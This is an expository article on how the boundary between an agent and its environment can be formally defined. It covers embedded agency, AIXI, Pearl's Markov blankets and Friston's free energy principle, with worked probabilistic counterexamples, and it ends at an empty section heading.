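# Formal definitions of the boundary between an agent and its environment

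## Why an embedded agent has no given edge

Here, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as an animal, a robot, or a chess program. Its boundary is the part of the world that separates its inside from everything outside it. For a cell, this is roughly the membrane. Most mathematical theories of agents take the boundary as given. This works for a chess program, because its programmer has specified which board positions it takes as input and which moves it can output. The boundary is harder to define for an embedded agent, which is part of the world it models and acts on. The agent is made of the same parts as the rest of that world and follows the same laws, and those laws don't specify where the agent ends.

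There are two main attempts to define the missing edge. Karl Friston's theory of active inference applies Markov blankets, a notion from statistics, to living things, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch published a definition of a living system's boundary in 2022. Both respond to a difficulty in the standard model of an agent.

### The edge in the standard model

That model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent sends an action, the environment sends back an observation, and the exchange repeats. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives a spare version. It begins with an interface, which is a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations, each with at least two members. A history is an alternating sequence of actions and observations. An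 agent is a function that takes any history ending in an observation and returns probabilities for the next action. An environment is a function that takes any history ending in an action and returns probabilities for the next observation.

The terms "agent" and "environment" have no meaning until someone specifies the interface between them. Even then, the formalism treats the two alike. Abel and colleagues note that swapping the interface's two sets turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent, so the modeller must also declare which one is the agent. This arrangement, in which agent and environment are separate from the start and interact only through fixed inputs and outputs, is called the Cartesian split, after René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are distinct substances.

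Modellers disagree about where to draw the line between agent and environment, even when they use nearly the same rule. The usual convention in reinforcement learning is that anything the agent cannot change at will is outside it, so a robot's motors, joints and sensors count as environment. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a review of AI systems with bodies, counts the body as part of the agent because the agent can change it, for instance by choosing a different gripper for a task.

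Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that pre-processes its input before choosing an action. Suppose the program shrinks a camera image. A theorist can count the shrinking as the environment's last step or the agent's first. The program runs the same way in both cases, but the optimal value function (the best total reward obtainable after each action in each situation) will generally differ. If the shrinking belongs to the environment, two scenes that shrink to the same small image look like one situation to the agent. Jiang notes that many existing algorithms behave identically wherever the theorist draws the boundary.

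Engineers can work without a given edge between agent and environment because they built the interface and know which wire carries what. But even they can lose track of the boundary. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) raises the case of a simulation written as one long run of instructions, where it may be unclear which lines of code are the agent. Nobody built a bacterium's interface, so its boundary can't be found by consulting a designer.

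### Alexei, Emmy and a dented robot

Demski and Garrabrant, of the AI safety nonprofit the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain what is wrong with assuming a split between agent and environment in *Embedded Agents* (2018) and, at greater length, in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to improve, so she has no such function to feed her choices into, and those choices are themselves facts about the world.

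Demski and Garrabrant list four features of agents like Emmy. These agents lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of parts similar to those around them. The lack of well-defined channels matters most for boundaries, and the other three features help explain it.

In the standard model of a warehouse robot with a camera, wheels and an onboard computer, camera frames go in and wheel commands come out. But if a pallet falls on the robot, dents its casing and flips a few bits in its memory, the environment has changed the robot's internal state without going through the camera.

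Suppose a technician uploads new software to a robot, overwriting its policy. In the standard model, the agent is its policy, the function from histories to actions, and observations are inputs that cannot replace that function. The purest case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner, which considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in its environment can overwrite its policy. One could try to save the model by counting the upload as another observation, but then dents, heat and worn bearings would have to count too, and nobody can write down the interface before examining the world.

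Finally, the company copies the software onto a second robot. If both machines have run the same code through the same experiences, they will tend to make the same choices. Demski and Garrabrant observe that whether each one controls one body or two depends on how you draw the boundary around "yourself". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that a copy poses a more serious problem for AIXI, because a world containing a second AIXI is not computable in the required sense and so falls outside all of the first one's hypotheses.

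The lack of a given edge also causes problems for decision-making. The textbook agent picks the action $a$ with the highest score $f(a)$, which requires outcomes to be a function of actions. An agent that reasons about itself as part of the world may work out that it will not take action $A$. It then assigns $A$ probability zero, so the probability of any outcome given $A$ is $0/0$, which is undefined.

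Attempts to weaken the split between agent and environment have tended to keep the interface between them. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant, joint AIXI, that predicts its own actions and its percepts with the same rules, so actions lose their special status, but the history still alternates between slots for actions and slots for percepts. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026), Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues cite embedded agency as their inspiration and describe agent and environment as a single joint process, but they too define it over given sets of actions and observations. At the far extreme, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed in 2012 an agent that is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine computing the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Their doubt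 seems fair, since without an interface nothing distinguishes those bits from the rest of the tape.

### What a definition should deliver

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) places an agent inside a world such as Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of live and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The current states of any finite patch and the ring of cells around it determine the patch's next state. Lewandowski and colleagues call this ring a boundary-space, and they prove that an automaton inside the patch that takes the ring as its input is equivalent to a standard agent in a partially observable environment. The agent is then part of the world and smaller than it. But every finite patch has such a ring, even a patch of permanently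 dead cells, so the theorist still has to choose the patch.

So a definition should pick out the agent from a description that does not mention agents. The description can refer to cells, particles and probabilities, but "sensor" and "action" have to be derived from it. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) frames the problem in terms of physics. The same laws hold in a volume of space that contains a human and in one that does not, yet the two volumes plainly differ, and what the difference consists of is an open question. It may not lie in the physics alone. *Agency in Physics* (2020) treats agency as a way of describing things that leaves out some physical links. A person pushing a piston and a wind pushing air downhill can both compress a gas, and on this view the person is an agent only because the describer chooses to ignore what moved the person.

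A definition also has to tolerate leaks. Heat passes through the robot's casing whatever the camera is doing, and if a boundary had to be perfectly sealed, nothing would count as an agent. The definition therefore needs a number for how much gets through. This makes the previous requirement harder to meet, because allowing more leakage lets in more patches that nobody would call agents.

The boundary must follow the agent through change. The robot drives to another aisle and gets new wheels, so a fixed list of places or parts will stop describing it. Finding the boundary again at each moment is not enough either. Biehl points out that someone then has to match the structures at one time step with those at the next, and that this matching is often easy but usually fails when similar structures collide.

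The definition should also distinguish inputs from outputs. Swapping actions and observations exchanges the roles of agent and environment, so a method that found the boundary but not the direction in which signals cross it could not tell the robot from the warehouse.

### Probability and causality in three bits

The definitions use a few tools from probability and causal modelling, and three bits are enough to introduce these tools. A random variable is a quantity with a probability for each value it might take. Let $E$ be a fair coin flip representing a fact about the environment, such as whether an obstacle blocks the aisle (1) or not (0). A sensor reading $P$ copies $E$ with probability 0.9 and otherwise shows the opposite. A memory bit $V$ copies $P$, again with probability 0.9. The letters come from Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), where $E$ is the environment, $P$ is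 the passive boundary (through which the outside affects the inside), and $V$ is the viscera (the inside).

$V$ agrees with $E$ when both copies are faithful or when both go wrong:

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

Someone who sees only $E$ can therefore predict $V$ correctly with probability 0.82. If they also learn that $P=1$, the chance that $V=1$ is 0.9 whether $E$ is 0 or 1. Once they know $P$, learning $E$ doesn't improve their prediction. This is called conditional independence, written $\Pr(V \mid P, E) = \Pr(V \mid P)$, and statisticians say that $P$ screens off $E$ from $V$. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off everything inside it from everything outside.

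$E$, $P$ and $V$, in that order, form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. Critch and Biehl both model an entire world as a Markov chain in time, so the probabilities of the next state depend only on the complete current state.

Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, measures in bits how much one variable tells about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Here $I(E;P)$ is about 0.53 bits and $I(E;V)$ about 0.32, since the second noisy copy loses some of what the first preserved. Conditional mutual information is the same measure when a third variable is already known:

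$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = \sum_{x,y,z} \Pr(x,y,z)\,\log_2 \frac{\Pr(x,y \mid z)}{\Pr(x \mid z)\,\Pr(y \mid z)}.$$

It is zero exactly when $Z$ screens off $X$ from $Y$, so $I(V;E \mid P)=0$ in the example.

That makes $I(V;E \mid P)$ a natural measure of leaks. Suppose the dented robot's memory bit $V$ copies $E$ directly one time in ten, bypassing the sensor, and works as before the rest of the time. Given $P=1$, the chance that $V=1$ is now 0.91 if $E=1$ and 0.81 if $E=0$, and $I(V;E \mid P)$ rises to about 0.006 bits. That is tiny for a bypass that operates a tenth of the time, because $P$ already carries most of the information about $E$. With a perfect sensor, $P$ would always equal $E$, and the measure would be exactly zero even with the bypass in place. A zero means only that $E$ adds no information about $V$ beyond what $P$ provides under the current probabilities, so a physical path from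 $E$ to $V$ may still exist.

A Bayes net is a diagram of such dependencies. Each variable gets arrows from the variables it directly depends on, and the joint probability is the product of each variable's probability given those variables. For the undented robot, the diagram is $E \to P \to V$ and the product is $\Pr(E)\Pr(P \mid E)\Pr(V \mid P)$. There is no arrow from $E$ to $V$ because $P$ screens off $V$ from $E$. If $V$ were instead a fair coin, copied to $P$ and then to $E$ at the same rates, all eight combinations of the three bits would have the same probabilities as before. We therefore cannot tell from these probabilities which end is the robot and which is the warehouse without some further fact, such as which bit came first in time.

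A causal graph adds the claim that the arrows run from causes to effects, which is a claim about what happens under interventions. Intervening on a variable means setting it by hand, which cuts the arrows leading into it and leaves the others alone. Seeing $V=1$ raises the probability of an obstacle from 0.5 to 0.82. Setting $V$ to 1 leaves that probability at 0.5, because editing the robot's memory does not put a crate in the aisle. Setting $E$ to 1 does raise the probability that $V=1$ to 0.82. Demski and Garrabrant give an everyday example of confusing correlation with causation, in which a person carries an umbrella to make it rain.

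Interventions also reveal the bypass that the perfect sensor hid. If we fix $P$ at 1 and switch $E$ from 1 to 0, the probability that $V=1$ drops from 0.91 to 0.81.

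## Markov blankets in statistics and in active inference

Markov blankets come from the study of Bayes nets. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 as an aid to calculation. About 25 years later, Karl Friston began to treat a blanket as the boundary of a living thing.

### Pearl's definition

Take a Bayes net and pick one variable, $X$. A set $B$ of other variables is a Markov blanket of $X$ if someone who knows the values in $B$ can learn nothing more about $X$ from the rest of the net. With $R$ for all the remaining variables,

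$$\Pr(X \mid B, R) = \Pr(X \mid B).$$

There is a simple rule for reading a blanket off the diagram. Collect the parents of $X$ (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables it has arrows into), and the children's other parents. The rule follows from the way a Bayes net multiplies probabilities, with one factor per variable. To find how likely each value of $X$ is when everything else is fixed, we can drop every factor that doesn't mention $X$, which leaves

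$$\Pr(x \mid \text{everything else}) \;\propto\; \Pr(x \mid \text{parents of } x)\prod_{c}\Pr(c \mid \text{parents of } c),$$

where $c$ runs over the children of $X$. The only variables left in this expression are $X$, its parents, its children and the children's other parents. The same rule works for a group of variables, if we count only the parents, children and other parents that lie outside the group.

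*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with seven numbered variables. Variable 5 has parents 2 and 3 and children 6 and 7, and variable 4 is another parent of those children. The blanket of 5 is therefore {2, 3, 4, 6, 7}, and variable 1 is outside it.

The blanket includes the other parents of $X$'s children, even though they neither affect $X$ nor respond to it, because learning about a common effect can make its causes dependent. Suppose a warehouse robot halts ($H=1$) if its battery is flat ($B=1$), if an obstacle blocks the aisle ($E=1$), or both. Let $B$ and $E$ be independent fair coin flips. If we see the robot halt, three equally likely combinations remain, and two of them include a flat battery, so the probability of a flat battery is 2/3. If we then learn that the aisle is clear, the battery must be flat. If we learn instead that the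 aisle is blocked, the probability returns to 1/2. So $I(B;E)=0$, but $I(B;E \mid H)$ is about 0.19 bits, and the blanket for $B$ must contain $E$ as well as $H$.

A Markov blanket can include unnecessary variables. All the other variables together always form a blanket, but this blanket isn't useful. Pearl called a blanket a Markov boundary if removing any variable from it would break the independence. For the robot whose sensor reading $P$ copies the obstacle $E$ and whose memory bit $V$ copies $P$, the set $\{P, E\}$ is a blanket for $V$, and $\{P\}$ is the Markov boundary of $V$. A Markov boundary surrounds a chosen variable in a statistical model and need not be the boundary of an agent.

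A variable can also have more than one Markov boundary. If the sensor is perfect, $P$ and $E$ always agree, so each screens off $V$ from the other. The memory bit $V$ then has two Markov boundaries, $\{P\}$ and $\{E\}$, where $E$ is the state of the crate in the aisle.

### What the blanket was for

Blankets save work in Bayesian inference, which means working out the probabilities of hidden causes $x$ from data $y$. The exact answer, $p(x \mid y)$, usually takes too long to compute. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $q(x)$ and adjusts $q$ until it is as close to the exact answer as possible. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Since nobody can compute the divergence from an unknown answer, the method minimises a related quantity called variational free energy:

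$$F(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(x) - \ln p(x,y)] = D_{KL}\big[q(x)\,\|\,p(x \mid y)\big] - \ln p(y).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so lowering $F$ brings $q$ closer to the exact answer. The name comes from an analogy with physics, but $F$ is not a physical energy.

A common shortcut is to give each hidden variable its own factor in $q$ and improve the factors one at a time, averaging over the others. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, illustrate how a Markov blanket reduces this averaging, using a net of 18 hidden variables and two observed ones. With the blanket, improving the factor for their tenth variable requires averaging over only six other hidden variables instead of all 17.

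Early papers on active inference, Friston's account of perception and action, also used blankets in this way. The blankets added little, because the unknowns fell into only three groups, and the blanket of each group was the other two.

### From a set of variables to the edge of a cell

Bruineberg and colleagues date the change of use to Friston and Ao (2012) and Friston's *Life as we know it* (2013). Until then, Friston had argued that living things must minimise free energy because otherwise their states would disperse and they would cease to exist. *Life as we know it* reverses the argument, starting from a system that persists and has a Markov blanket and concluding that it will appear to minimise free energy. The blanket is now part of the world being described, and it separates an organism from its surroundings.

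Friston reasons that most forces act over short distances, so molecules deep inside a cell have no direct contact with molecules far outside it. Whatever lies between them, in this case the cell surface, should therefore form a blanket. Friston holds that a candle flame has no blanket, because gas streaming off it destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. Later writings extended the idea well beyond cells. *Answering Schrödinger's question* lists the surface of a cell, the sense organs, and "carefully chosen nodes of the World Wide Web surrounding a particular province" as possible blankets. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) stress in *On Bayesian Mechanics* that a blanket is a boundary between variables and need not be a surface in space, although the two may coincide.

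The 2013 paper sorts the world's variables into four kinds. Internal states ($\mu$) are the inside and external states ($\eta$) are the environment. The blanket between them consists of sensory states ($s$), which external states influence directly but internal states do not, and active states ($a$), which internal states influence directly but external states do not. Critch writes these four kinds as $V$, $E$, $P$ and $A$, respectively. For a cell, Friston suggests treating the membrane as the sensory states and the actin filaments of the cytoskeleton beneath it as the active states.

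The variables change according to four equations. A dot means rate of change, each $f$ is the predictable part of the change, and each $\omega$ is a random disturbance:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\dot{\eta} &= f_\eta(\eta, s, a) + \omega_\eta &\quad& (\text{no } \mu)\\
\dot{s} &= f_s(\eta, s, a) + \omega_s && (\text{no } \mu)\\
\dot{a} &= f_a(s, a, \mu) + \omega_a && (\text{no } \eta)\\
\dot{\mu} &= f_\mu(s, a, \mu) + \omega_\mu && (\text{no } \eta)
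\end{aligned}
$$

The notes on the right mark the four missing direct influences that define the boundary. The disturbances must also be independent of each other. If the same disturbance affected both the inside and the outside, the two would become correlated without anything passing through the boundary.

The robot that halts shows why the boundary has two parts. If a single boundary variable responded directly to both inside and outside, as the halt responds to the battery and the obstacle, knowing its value would make the two sides statistically dependent. The four equations avoid this because no variable has both $\mu$ and $\eta$ as direct causes.

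Despite their labels, "sensory" states may act directly on external states in the equations, and "active" states may act directly on internal states. If the cell's membrane pushes against its surroundings, that push comes from a "sensory" state. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that many other models of the loop between sensing and acting leave these connections out. They also find the literature unclear about the other parents of the internal states' children. Several papers define sensory states as the parents of internal states and active states as their children, without classifying these other parents. Friston's 2013 rule does cover them, since it classifies every state in the blanket by whether external states influence it.

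Friston tested the idea on a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 particles. Each had a position, a velocity and three chemical variables, and the chemistry of particles less than one unit apart was coupled. A third of the particles, chosen at random, could not influence the chemistry of others. After 2,048 simulated seconds, Friston recorded which particles had been coupled during the last 256, picked the eight most densely interconnected as the internal ones, and identified their blanket with Pearl's rule. The eight were close together with the blanket particles around them, rather like a cell. When Friston stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing their neighbours' chemistry, the arrangement fell apart.

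The blanket in Friston's simulation depends a good deal on his choices. He set the number of internal particles at eight. Bruineberg and colleagues object that he counted chemical influences as couplings but ignored the mechanical forces in the same simulation, without giving a reason. They are not surprised that the blanket surrounds the internal particles, since the particles are densely packed and interact only at short range. Using their own 18-variable network, they also show that choosing a different variable as internal yields a different blanket. Someone must therefore specify what is inside a system before Pearl's rule can be used to find its boundary. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* accepts this, describing a blanket as a set of states "that we use to stipulatively individuate a system".

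### From a blanket to inference

The free energy principle is Friston's theory that systems which persist behind a Markov blanket can be described as inferring their surroundings. A boundary can be defined without this claim, but the claim is why blankets matter in active inference, and it affects which kind of blanket the theory requires.

In his 2013 argument, Friston assumes that the world settles into a long-run pattern in which each state has a fixed probability $p^*$, equal to the share of time the world spends in it. A state's surprise is $-\ln p^*$, so rarer states have higher surprise. On average, the world drifts from rare states towards common ones, while random disturbances push it back out. Friston shows that this drift can be written as a climb up the slope of $\ln p^*$ plus a circulating motion that leaves the probability unchanged.

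Internal and active states take part in this climb, even though their equations don't contain the external states $\eta$. Friston explains this by averaging over the external states, so that internal and active states climb $\ln p^*(s,a,\mu)$, the log of the long-run probability of the internal and boundary states alone.

The next step is to attach to each internal state $\mu$ a probability distribution $q_\mu(\eta)$ over external states. Free energy is then

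$$F(s,a,\mu) = -\ln p^*(s,a,\mu) + D_{KL}\big[q_\mu(\eta)\,\|\,p^*(\eta \mid s,a,\mu)\big].$$

If inside and outside are independent given the boundary, $p^*(\eta \mid s,a,\mu)$ equals $p^*(\eta \mid s,a)$, the best possible estimate of the outside from the boundary. If $q_\mu$ matches this estimate, the divergence is zero and $F$ equals surprise. A system that drifts towards less surprising states then also reduces free energy, as variational inference does. Its internal states look like perception because they carry an estimate of the outside, and its active states look like purposeful action because they keep the system among its usual states. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) states that such a system "will appear to actively resist the dispersion of its Markov blanket".

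A later version of the argument shows more clearly what the inference amounts to. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, take the most likely internal state for each state of the boundary and check whether it can serve as a label for the right estimate of the outside. The robot's memory passes this test. When the sensor reads 1, the probability of an obstacle is 0.9 and the most likely value of the memory is 1. When it reads 0, the probability is 0.1 and the most likely value is 0. So we can let $V=1$ stand for "obstacle with probability 0.9" and $V=0$ for "obstacle with probability 0.1". The robot has calculated nothing, and its memory has a "belief" only in the sense that an observer who knows what each value stands for could infer one from it.

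If the memory bit is broken and always 0, it is independent of the obstacle, so the blanket still holds. But a single internal state can't label two different estimates, so the inside no longer encodes anything about the outside. A blanket is therefore not enough for inference, even in this thin sense. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa accept the distinction. They use "particle" for anything with a blanket and "cognitive particle" for one whose inside also encodes estimates of the outside, and note that earlier treatments took all particles to be cognitive by definition.

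Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, point out a related gap in the original proof. The proof's conclusion that $q_\mu$ must equal the best estimate rests on the slope of the divergence being zero, but the slope can be zero where the divergence isn't. They also give a counterexample to the 2013 lemma, but leave open whether the general idea can be repaired. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) replied in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* by discussing the circulating motion and the difference between exact and approximate inference.

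Even where the argument works, it applies to a great many things. Kirchhoff and colleagues apply it to two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam. The beam is the blanket, and its tiny movements bring the clocks into step, so the state of one is informative about the state of the other. They call this "mere active inference". An organism engages in "adaptive active inference", which requires a model of the consequences of its possible actions. For example, an animal that can't swim uses such a model to keep away from the riverbank. The distinction is sensible, but the extra requirement concerns what happens inside the blanket, so the blanket itself doesn't distinguish an animal from a clock.

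### Blankets within blankets

Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that there are Markov blankets at every level, from the parts of a cell up to the whole organism, and that the inside of each larger blanket is made up of smaller blankets and their contents. They argue that a blanket can sometimes extend beyond the organism into its surroundings, so an organism's boundary need not coincide with its skin.

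Nesting suits biology, since a liver cell keeps its own boundary while being part of a liver. But to argue for a blanket at every level, they reason only that we can tell organs apart, so each organ must have a blanket. Being able to tell two things apart is a much weaker condition than the two being statistically independent given a boundary.

The definition also lets in too many combinations. If two cells each have a blanket that separates their inside from everything else, the two blankets together separate both insides from everything else. This holds for neighbouring cells in one liver, but also for a liver cell in one person and a skin cell in another. Kirchhoff and colleagues avoid this result by speaking of a blanket of blankets only where the behaviour of the whole feeds back on the parts and holds them together. This feedback condition, rather than the blanket itself, would exclude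 the pair of cells from different people.

Friston recognized the problem in 2013, writing that there are "probably an uncountable number of Markov blankets in the universe" and asking what is special about those of living things. He conjectured that their blankets have unusually low entropy, meaning that they stay within a small range of states, but added that this couldn't be the whole answer because a petrified stone has low entropy too.

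### Three conditions with one name

Pearl's rule applies to diagrams without loops, but an agent and its environment form a loop, since actions change the world and the world changes what the agent senses. The usual remedy is to give each variable a separate copy for each moment. "Independent given the boundary" could then mean given the boundary's current state or given its entire past. Writers on active inference have used "Markov blanket" for at least three different conditions.

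A steady-state blanket is a condition on the long-run distribution. If the state of the boundary at a given moment is known, the state of the outside at that moment gives no further information about the inside. The review *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) presents the free energy principle with a blanket of this kind.

Separation over one time step restricts how the system changes. The next state of the inside may depend on the present inside and boundary, but not on the present outside, and the other missing influences are ruled out in the same way. The four equations of motion express this restriction for infinitesimally short steps. Friston used it as his formal condition in 2013, but Biehl and colleagues found that later papers had switched to the steady-state condition.

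For a path blanket, Sandved-Smith and Da Costa require the entire history of the inside to be independent of the entire history of the outside, given the entire history of the boundary.

Adding a shutter to the robot's camera can make the steady-state condition fail while the one-step and path conditions still hold. While the shutter is open, the sensor and the memory copy as before. When it closes, the sensor goes blank, but the crate stays in the aisle and the memory keeps its value. The blank sensor then carries no information about the obstacle, while the memory still holds about 0.32 bits. If crates come and go and the shutter keeps opening and closing, such moments recur for as long as the robot runs, so there is no steady-state blanket. The one-step condition holds because the obstacle still affects the memory only through the sensor. The path condition holds because the sensor's full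 record includes what it read before it went blank.

| Condition | Formula | Robot with a shutter |
|---|---|---|
| Steady-state blanket | $I(\mu_t;\eta_t \mid s_t,a_t)=0$ in the long-run distribution | Fails |
| Separation over one time step | $I(\mu_{t+1};\eta_t \mid \mu_t,s_t,a_t)=0$, and likewise for the other missing influences | Holds |
| Path blanket | $I(\mu_{0:T};\eta_{0:T} \mid s_{0:T},a_{0:T})=0$ | Holds |

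The robot's memory makes the steady-state condition fail. An agent that remembers something its senses no longer show will usually violate this condition, which makes it a poor definition of an agent's boundary. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) largely agree in *Embracing sensorimotor history*. They see little reason to expect internal and external states to be independent given the present sensory and active states, but under mild assumptions they expect independence given the history of those states. A steady-state blanket also does not imply gaps in the equations of motion, since Biehl and colleagues constructed a system that has the blanket but lacks the gaps.

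Supporters of the free energy principle have partly shifted their attention to paths. According to Ramstead and colleagues, work from about 2012 to 2019 focused on the long-run distribution of states, but the most general form of the principle uses paths and doesn't assume that the world settles into a steady state. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa add that the equations of motion guarantee a path blanket when the disturbances are independent. They claim this even for a simpler version where the whole boundary may respond to both sides. This can't be true in general, because such a boundary is a common effect of the inside and the outside, like the robot's halt.

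The four-part version gives a path blanket if inside and outside are independent, given the boundary, when the record begins. A robot delivered with a map of the warehouse in its memory doesn't meet this condition, because its memory already matches the aisles and nothing in its sensor record accounts for the match. To restore the path blanket, the record would have to extend back to the survey used to draw the map.

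## When limited physical contact produces a Markov blanket

A system's boundary is not necessarily a Markov blanket just because the inside and outside touch only through it. Friston infers a blanket from limited contact in his argument from short-range forces, and other writers still make the same inference. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the free energy principle to product design, defines a blanket by conditional independence, but then identifies a cup's blanket with the wall, rim and handle because they are the places "through which all causal influence" between interior and exterior must pass.

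This step can fail for a steady-state blanket, as it did for the robot with the shuttered camera. That robot has a sensor that goes blank, but the step also fails in a much simpler system.

### A counterexample with three variables

Let $s$ be a variable outside the system, $b$ its boundary and $z$ a variable inside. (In this example $s$ does not stand for sensory states.) For instance, $s$ could be the position of a drifting crate, $b$ a sensor reading that trails the crate, and $z$ a memory value that trails the sensor. They change as follows:

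$$
\begin{aligned}
ds &= -s\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dW_s\\
db &= (s-b)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dW_b\\
dz &= (b-z)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dW_z
\end{aligned}
$$

The first term on each line is the predictable change over a short time $dt$. The second is a random disturbance with variance $2\,dt$, independent of the disturbances on the other two lines. The variables $s$ and $z$ affect each other only through $b$.

Because the equations are linear, the long-run distribution is Gaussian, and its covariances determine it completely (all the means are zero). In the long run the average of every product stops changing, which gives one equation per product. For $sb$, the average of $s(s-b)-sb$ must be zero, so $\mathbb{E}[s^2]=2\,\mathbb{E}[sb]$. The disturbances add 2 to the equation for each square and nothing to the others. Solving the equations one after another gives

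$$\mathbb{E}[s^2]=1,\quad \mathbb{E}[sb]=\tfrac12,\quad \mathbb{E}[b^2]=\tfrac32,\quad \mathbb{E}[sz]=\tfrac14,\quad \mathbb{E}[bz]=\tfrac78,\quad \mathbb{E}[z^2]=\tfrac{15}{8}.$$

For Gaussian variables, the covariance that remains between $s$ and $z$ once $b$ is known is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s,z\mid b)=\mathbb{E}[sz]-\frac{\mathbb{E}[sb]\,\mathbb{E}[bz]}{\mathbb{E}[b^2]}=\frac14-\frac{\frac12\cdot\frac78}{\frac32}=-\frac1{24}.$$

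A steady-state blanket would require this value to be zero. The memory breaks the condition because it depends on the sensor's earlier readings as well as its present one. Suppose the sensor reads 1. If the crate is at 3, the reading is probably rising towards 3 and was below 1 a moment ago, so the memory is probably lower than it would otherwise be. The crate's position therefore provides information about the sensor's past that the present reading does not.

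The leak is small, with a correlation between $s$ and $z$ given $b$ of about $-0.04$ and a conditional mutual information of about 0.001 bits. If we give both couplings a strength $k$, so that the sensor follows $ks$ and the memory follows $kb$, the conditional covariance becomes $-k^4/(16+8k^2)$, which is about $-0.000006$ at $k=0.1$. Weak contact can therefore produce a very close approximation to a steady-state blanket without producing an exact one.

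The result changes if influence runs both ways with equal strength:

$$
\begin{aligned}
ds &= (-s+\tfrac12 b)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dW_s\\
db &= (\tfrac12 s-b+\tfrac12 z)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dW_b\\
dz &= (\tfrac12 b-z)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dW_z
\end{aligned}
$$

Now $\mathbb{E}[sz]=\frac12$, $\mathbb{E}[sb]=\mathbb{E}[bz]=1$ and $\mathbb{E}[b^2]=2$, so the conditional covariance is $\frac12-\frac{1\cdot1}{2}=0$ and the blanket is exact. With symmetric couplings and equal noise, the system reaches equilibrium in the physicist's sense, where every change is as frequent as its reverse. Living things take in energy and stay away from equilibrium, so they are poorly modeled by the case in which the inference works best.

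### Path blankets and common effects

A path blanket requires independence given the boundary's whole record, and the one-way chain meets this condition. To see why, divide time into short steps. The probability of a complete history is the probability of the starting state times one factor for each variable at each step:

$$\Pr(s_0,b_0,z_0)\prod_t \big[\Pr(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)\,\Pr(b_{t+1}\mid s_t,b_t)\big]\,\Pr(z_{t+1}\mid b_t,z_t).$$

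For a fixed history of $b$, the factors in square brackets depend only on $s$, and the last factor depends only on $z$. If $s_0$ and $z_0$ are independent given $b_0$, the whole expression is a function of the history of $s$ times a function of the history of $z$, so the two histories are conditionally independent given the history of $b$.

The same argument covers Friston's four-part boundary, where no variable responds directly to both inside and outside.

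The argument breaks down if one boundary variable responds directly to both sides. Let $s$ and $z$ each drift back towards zero independently, and let the boundary follow their sum, $db=(s+z-b)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dW_b$. Over a short step $\Delta t$, the factor for $b$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left[-\frac{\big(\Delta b-(s+z-b)\Delta t\big)^2}{4\Delta t}\right].$$

Expanding the square produces a factor $e^{-sz\Delta t/2}$, which can't be written as a function of $s$ times a function of $z$. The record of $b$ gives a noisy reading of $s+z$, so for a given record, a higher $s$ makes a lower $z$ more likely. The robot's halt made its battery and the obstacle dependent in the same way.

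The table gives the covariance between inside and outside for all three systems. The last column applies to moments far from either end of a long record.

| System | Given the boundary's present value | Given the boundary's whole record |
|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | −0.042 | 0 |
| Symmetric chain | 0 | −0.09 |
| Boundary follows the sum of both sides | −0.125 | −0.21 |

The first two systems show that neither kind of blanket implies the other. In the symmetric chain, the two sides are independent given the boundary's present value, but they become dependent when its history is also given, because $b$ responds to both sides.

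These examples bear on a general claim in Beck and Ramstead (2025), *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. In their equations, the outside changes in response to $s$ and $b$, the inside in response to $b$ and $z$, and the boundary in response to all three, with independent noise. They conclude that such a system has a path blanket, because a known path of $b$ acts as a known driving force on two separate subsystems.

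That reasoning would be right if we set $b$ ourselves. When we only observe $b$, its movements also carry information about what caused them. The last two systems in the table satisfy Beck and Ramstead's equations but have no path blanket, so the conclusion needs a further condition, such as each boundary variable responding directly to at most one side. Beck and Ramstead also consider a boundary divided into active and sensory states, but the division is based on which side each state influences and doesn't restrict what each state responds to.

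### The dispute over steady-state blankets

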